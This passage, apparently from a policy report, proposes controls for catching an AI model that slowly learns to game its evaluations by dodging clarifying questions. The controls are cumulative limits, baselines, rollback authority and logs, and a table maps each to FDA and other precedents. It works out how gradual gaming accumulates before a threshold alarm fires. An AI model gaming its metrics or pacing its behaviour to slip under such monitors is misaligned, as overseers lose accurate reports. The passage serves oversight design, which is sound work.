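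The cumulative limit is the main protection against slow gaming. Suppose it lets dodges make up at most 5% of clarifying questions. In the running example, this share rises by about 0.11 percentage points per checkpoint, so it reaches the limit after 45 checkpoints, or a little over nine days. By then, auditors reading 150 questions a day would expect to find seven or eight dodges daily, though by chance the alarm could come a few days early or late.

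| Rule | Precedent | Part without a known precedent |
|---|---|---|
| First baseline | FDA comparison with the original device, and the fixed reference in Afdideh and colleagues | Archiving a detector and its trusted set |
| Release | FDA testing against the original and last versions, as with Fibresolve | Applying it to gaming every five hours |
| Cumulative limits | Oxford's proposed drift bounds, and the accumulation rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy | A gaming limit that outside evaluators can't reset |
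| Renewal | FDA review before a modified device becomes a standard for comparison | An independent signature for a detector's trusted set |
| Log | FDA record-keeping, and Oxford's proposed update logs | Recording detection rates at each renewal |
| Rollback | FDA questions about rollback criteria, and the separate alarm in Afdideh and colleagues | Authority held outside the product team |
| Changes to the rules | FDA review of changes to a plan | Applying it to alarm thresholds inside a company |

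The precedents come mostly from medical devices, which change far less often than models that keep learning, and some are proposals that nobody has put into practice. The weakest point is probably the reviewers' independence. Giving them separate targets helps, but they still work for a company that benefits when the product does well. Standing access for outside evaluators would reduce that pressure, particularly if they could read the log and rerun January's tests without asking the product team.
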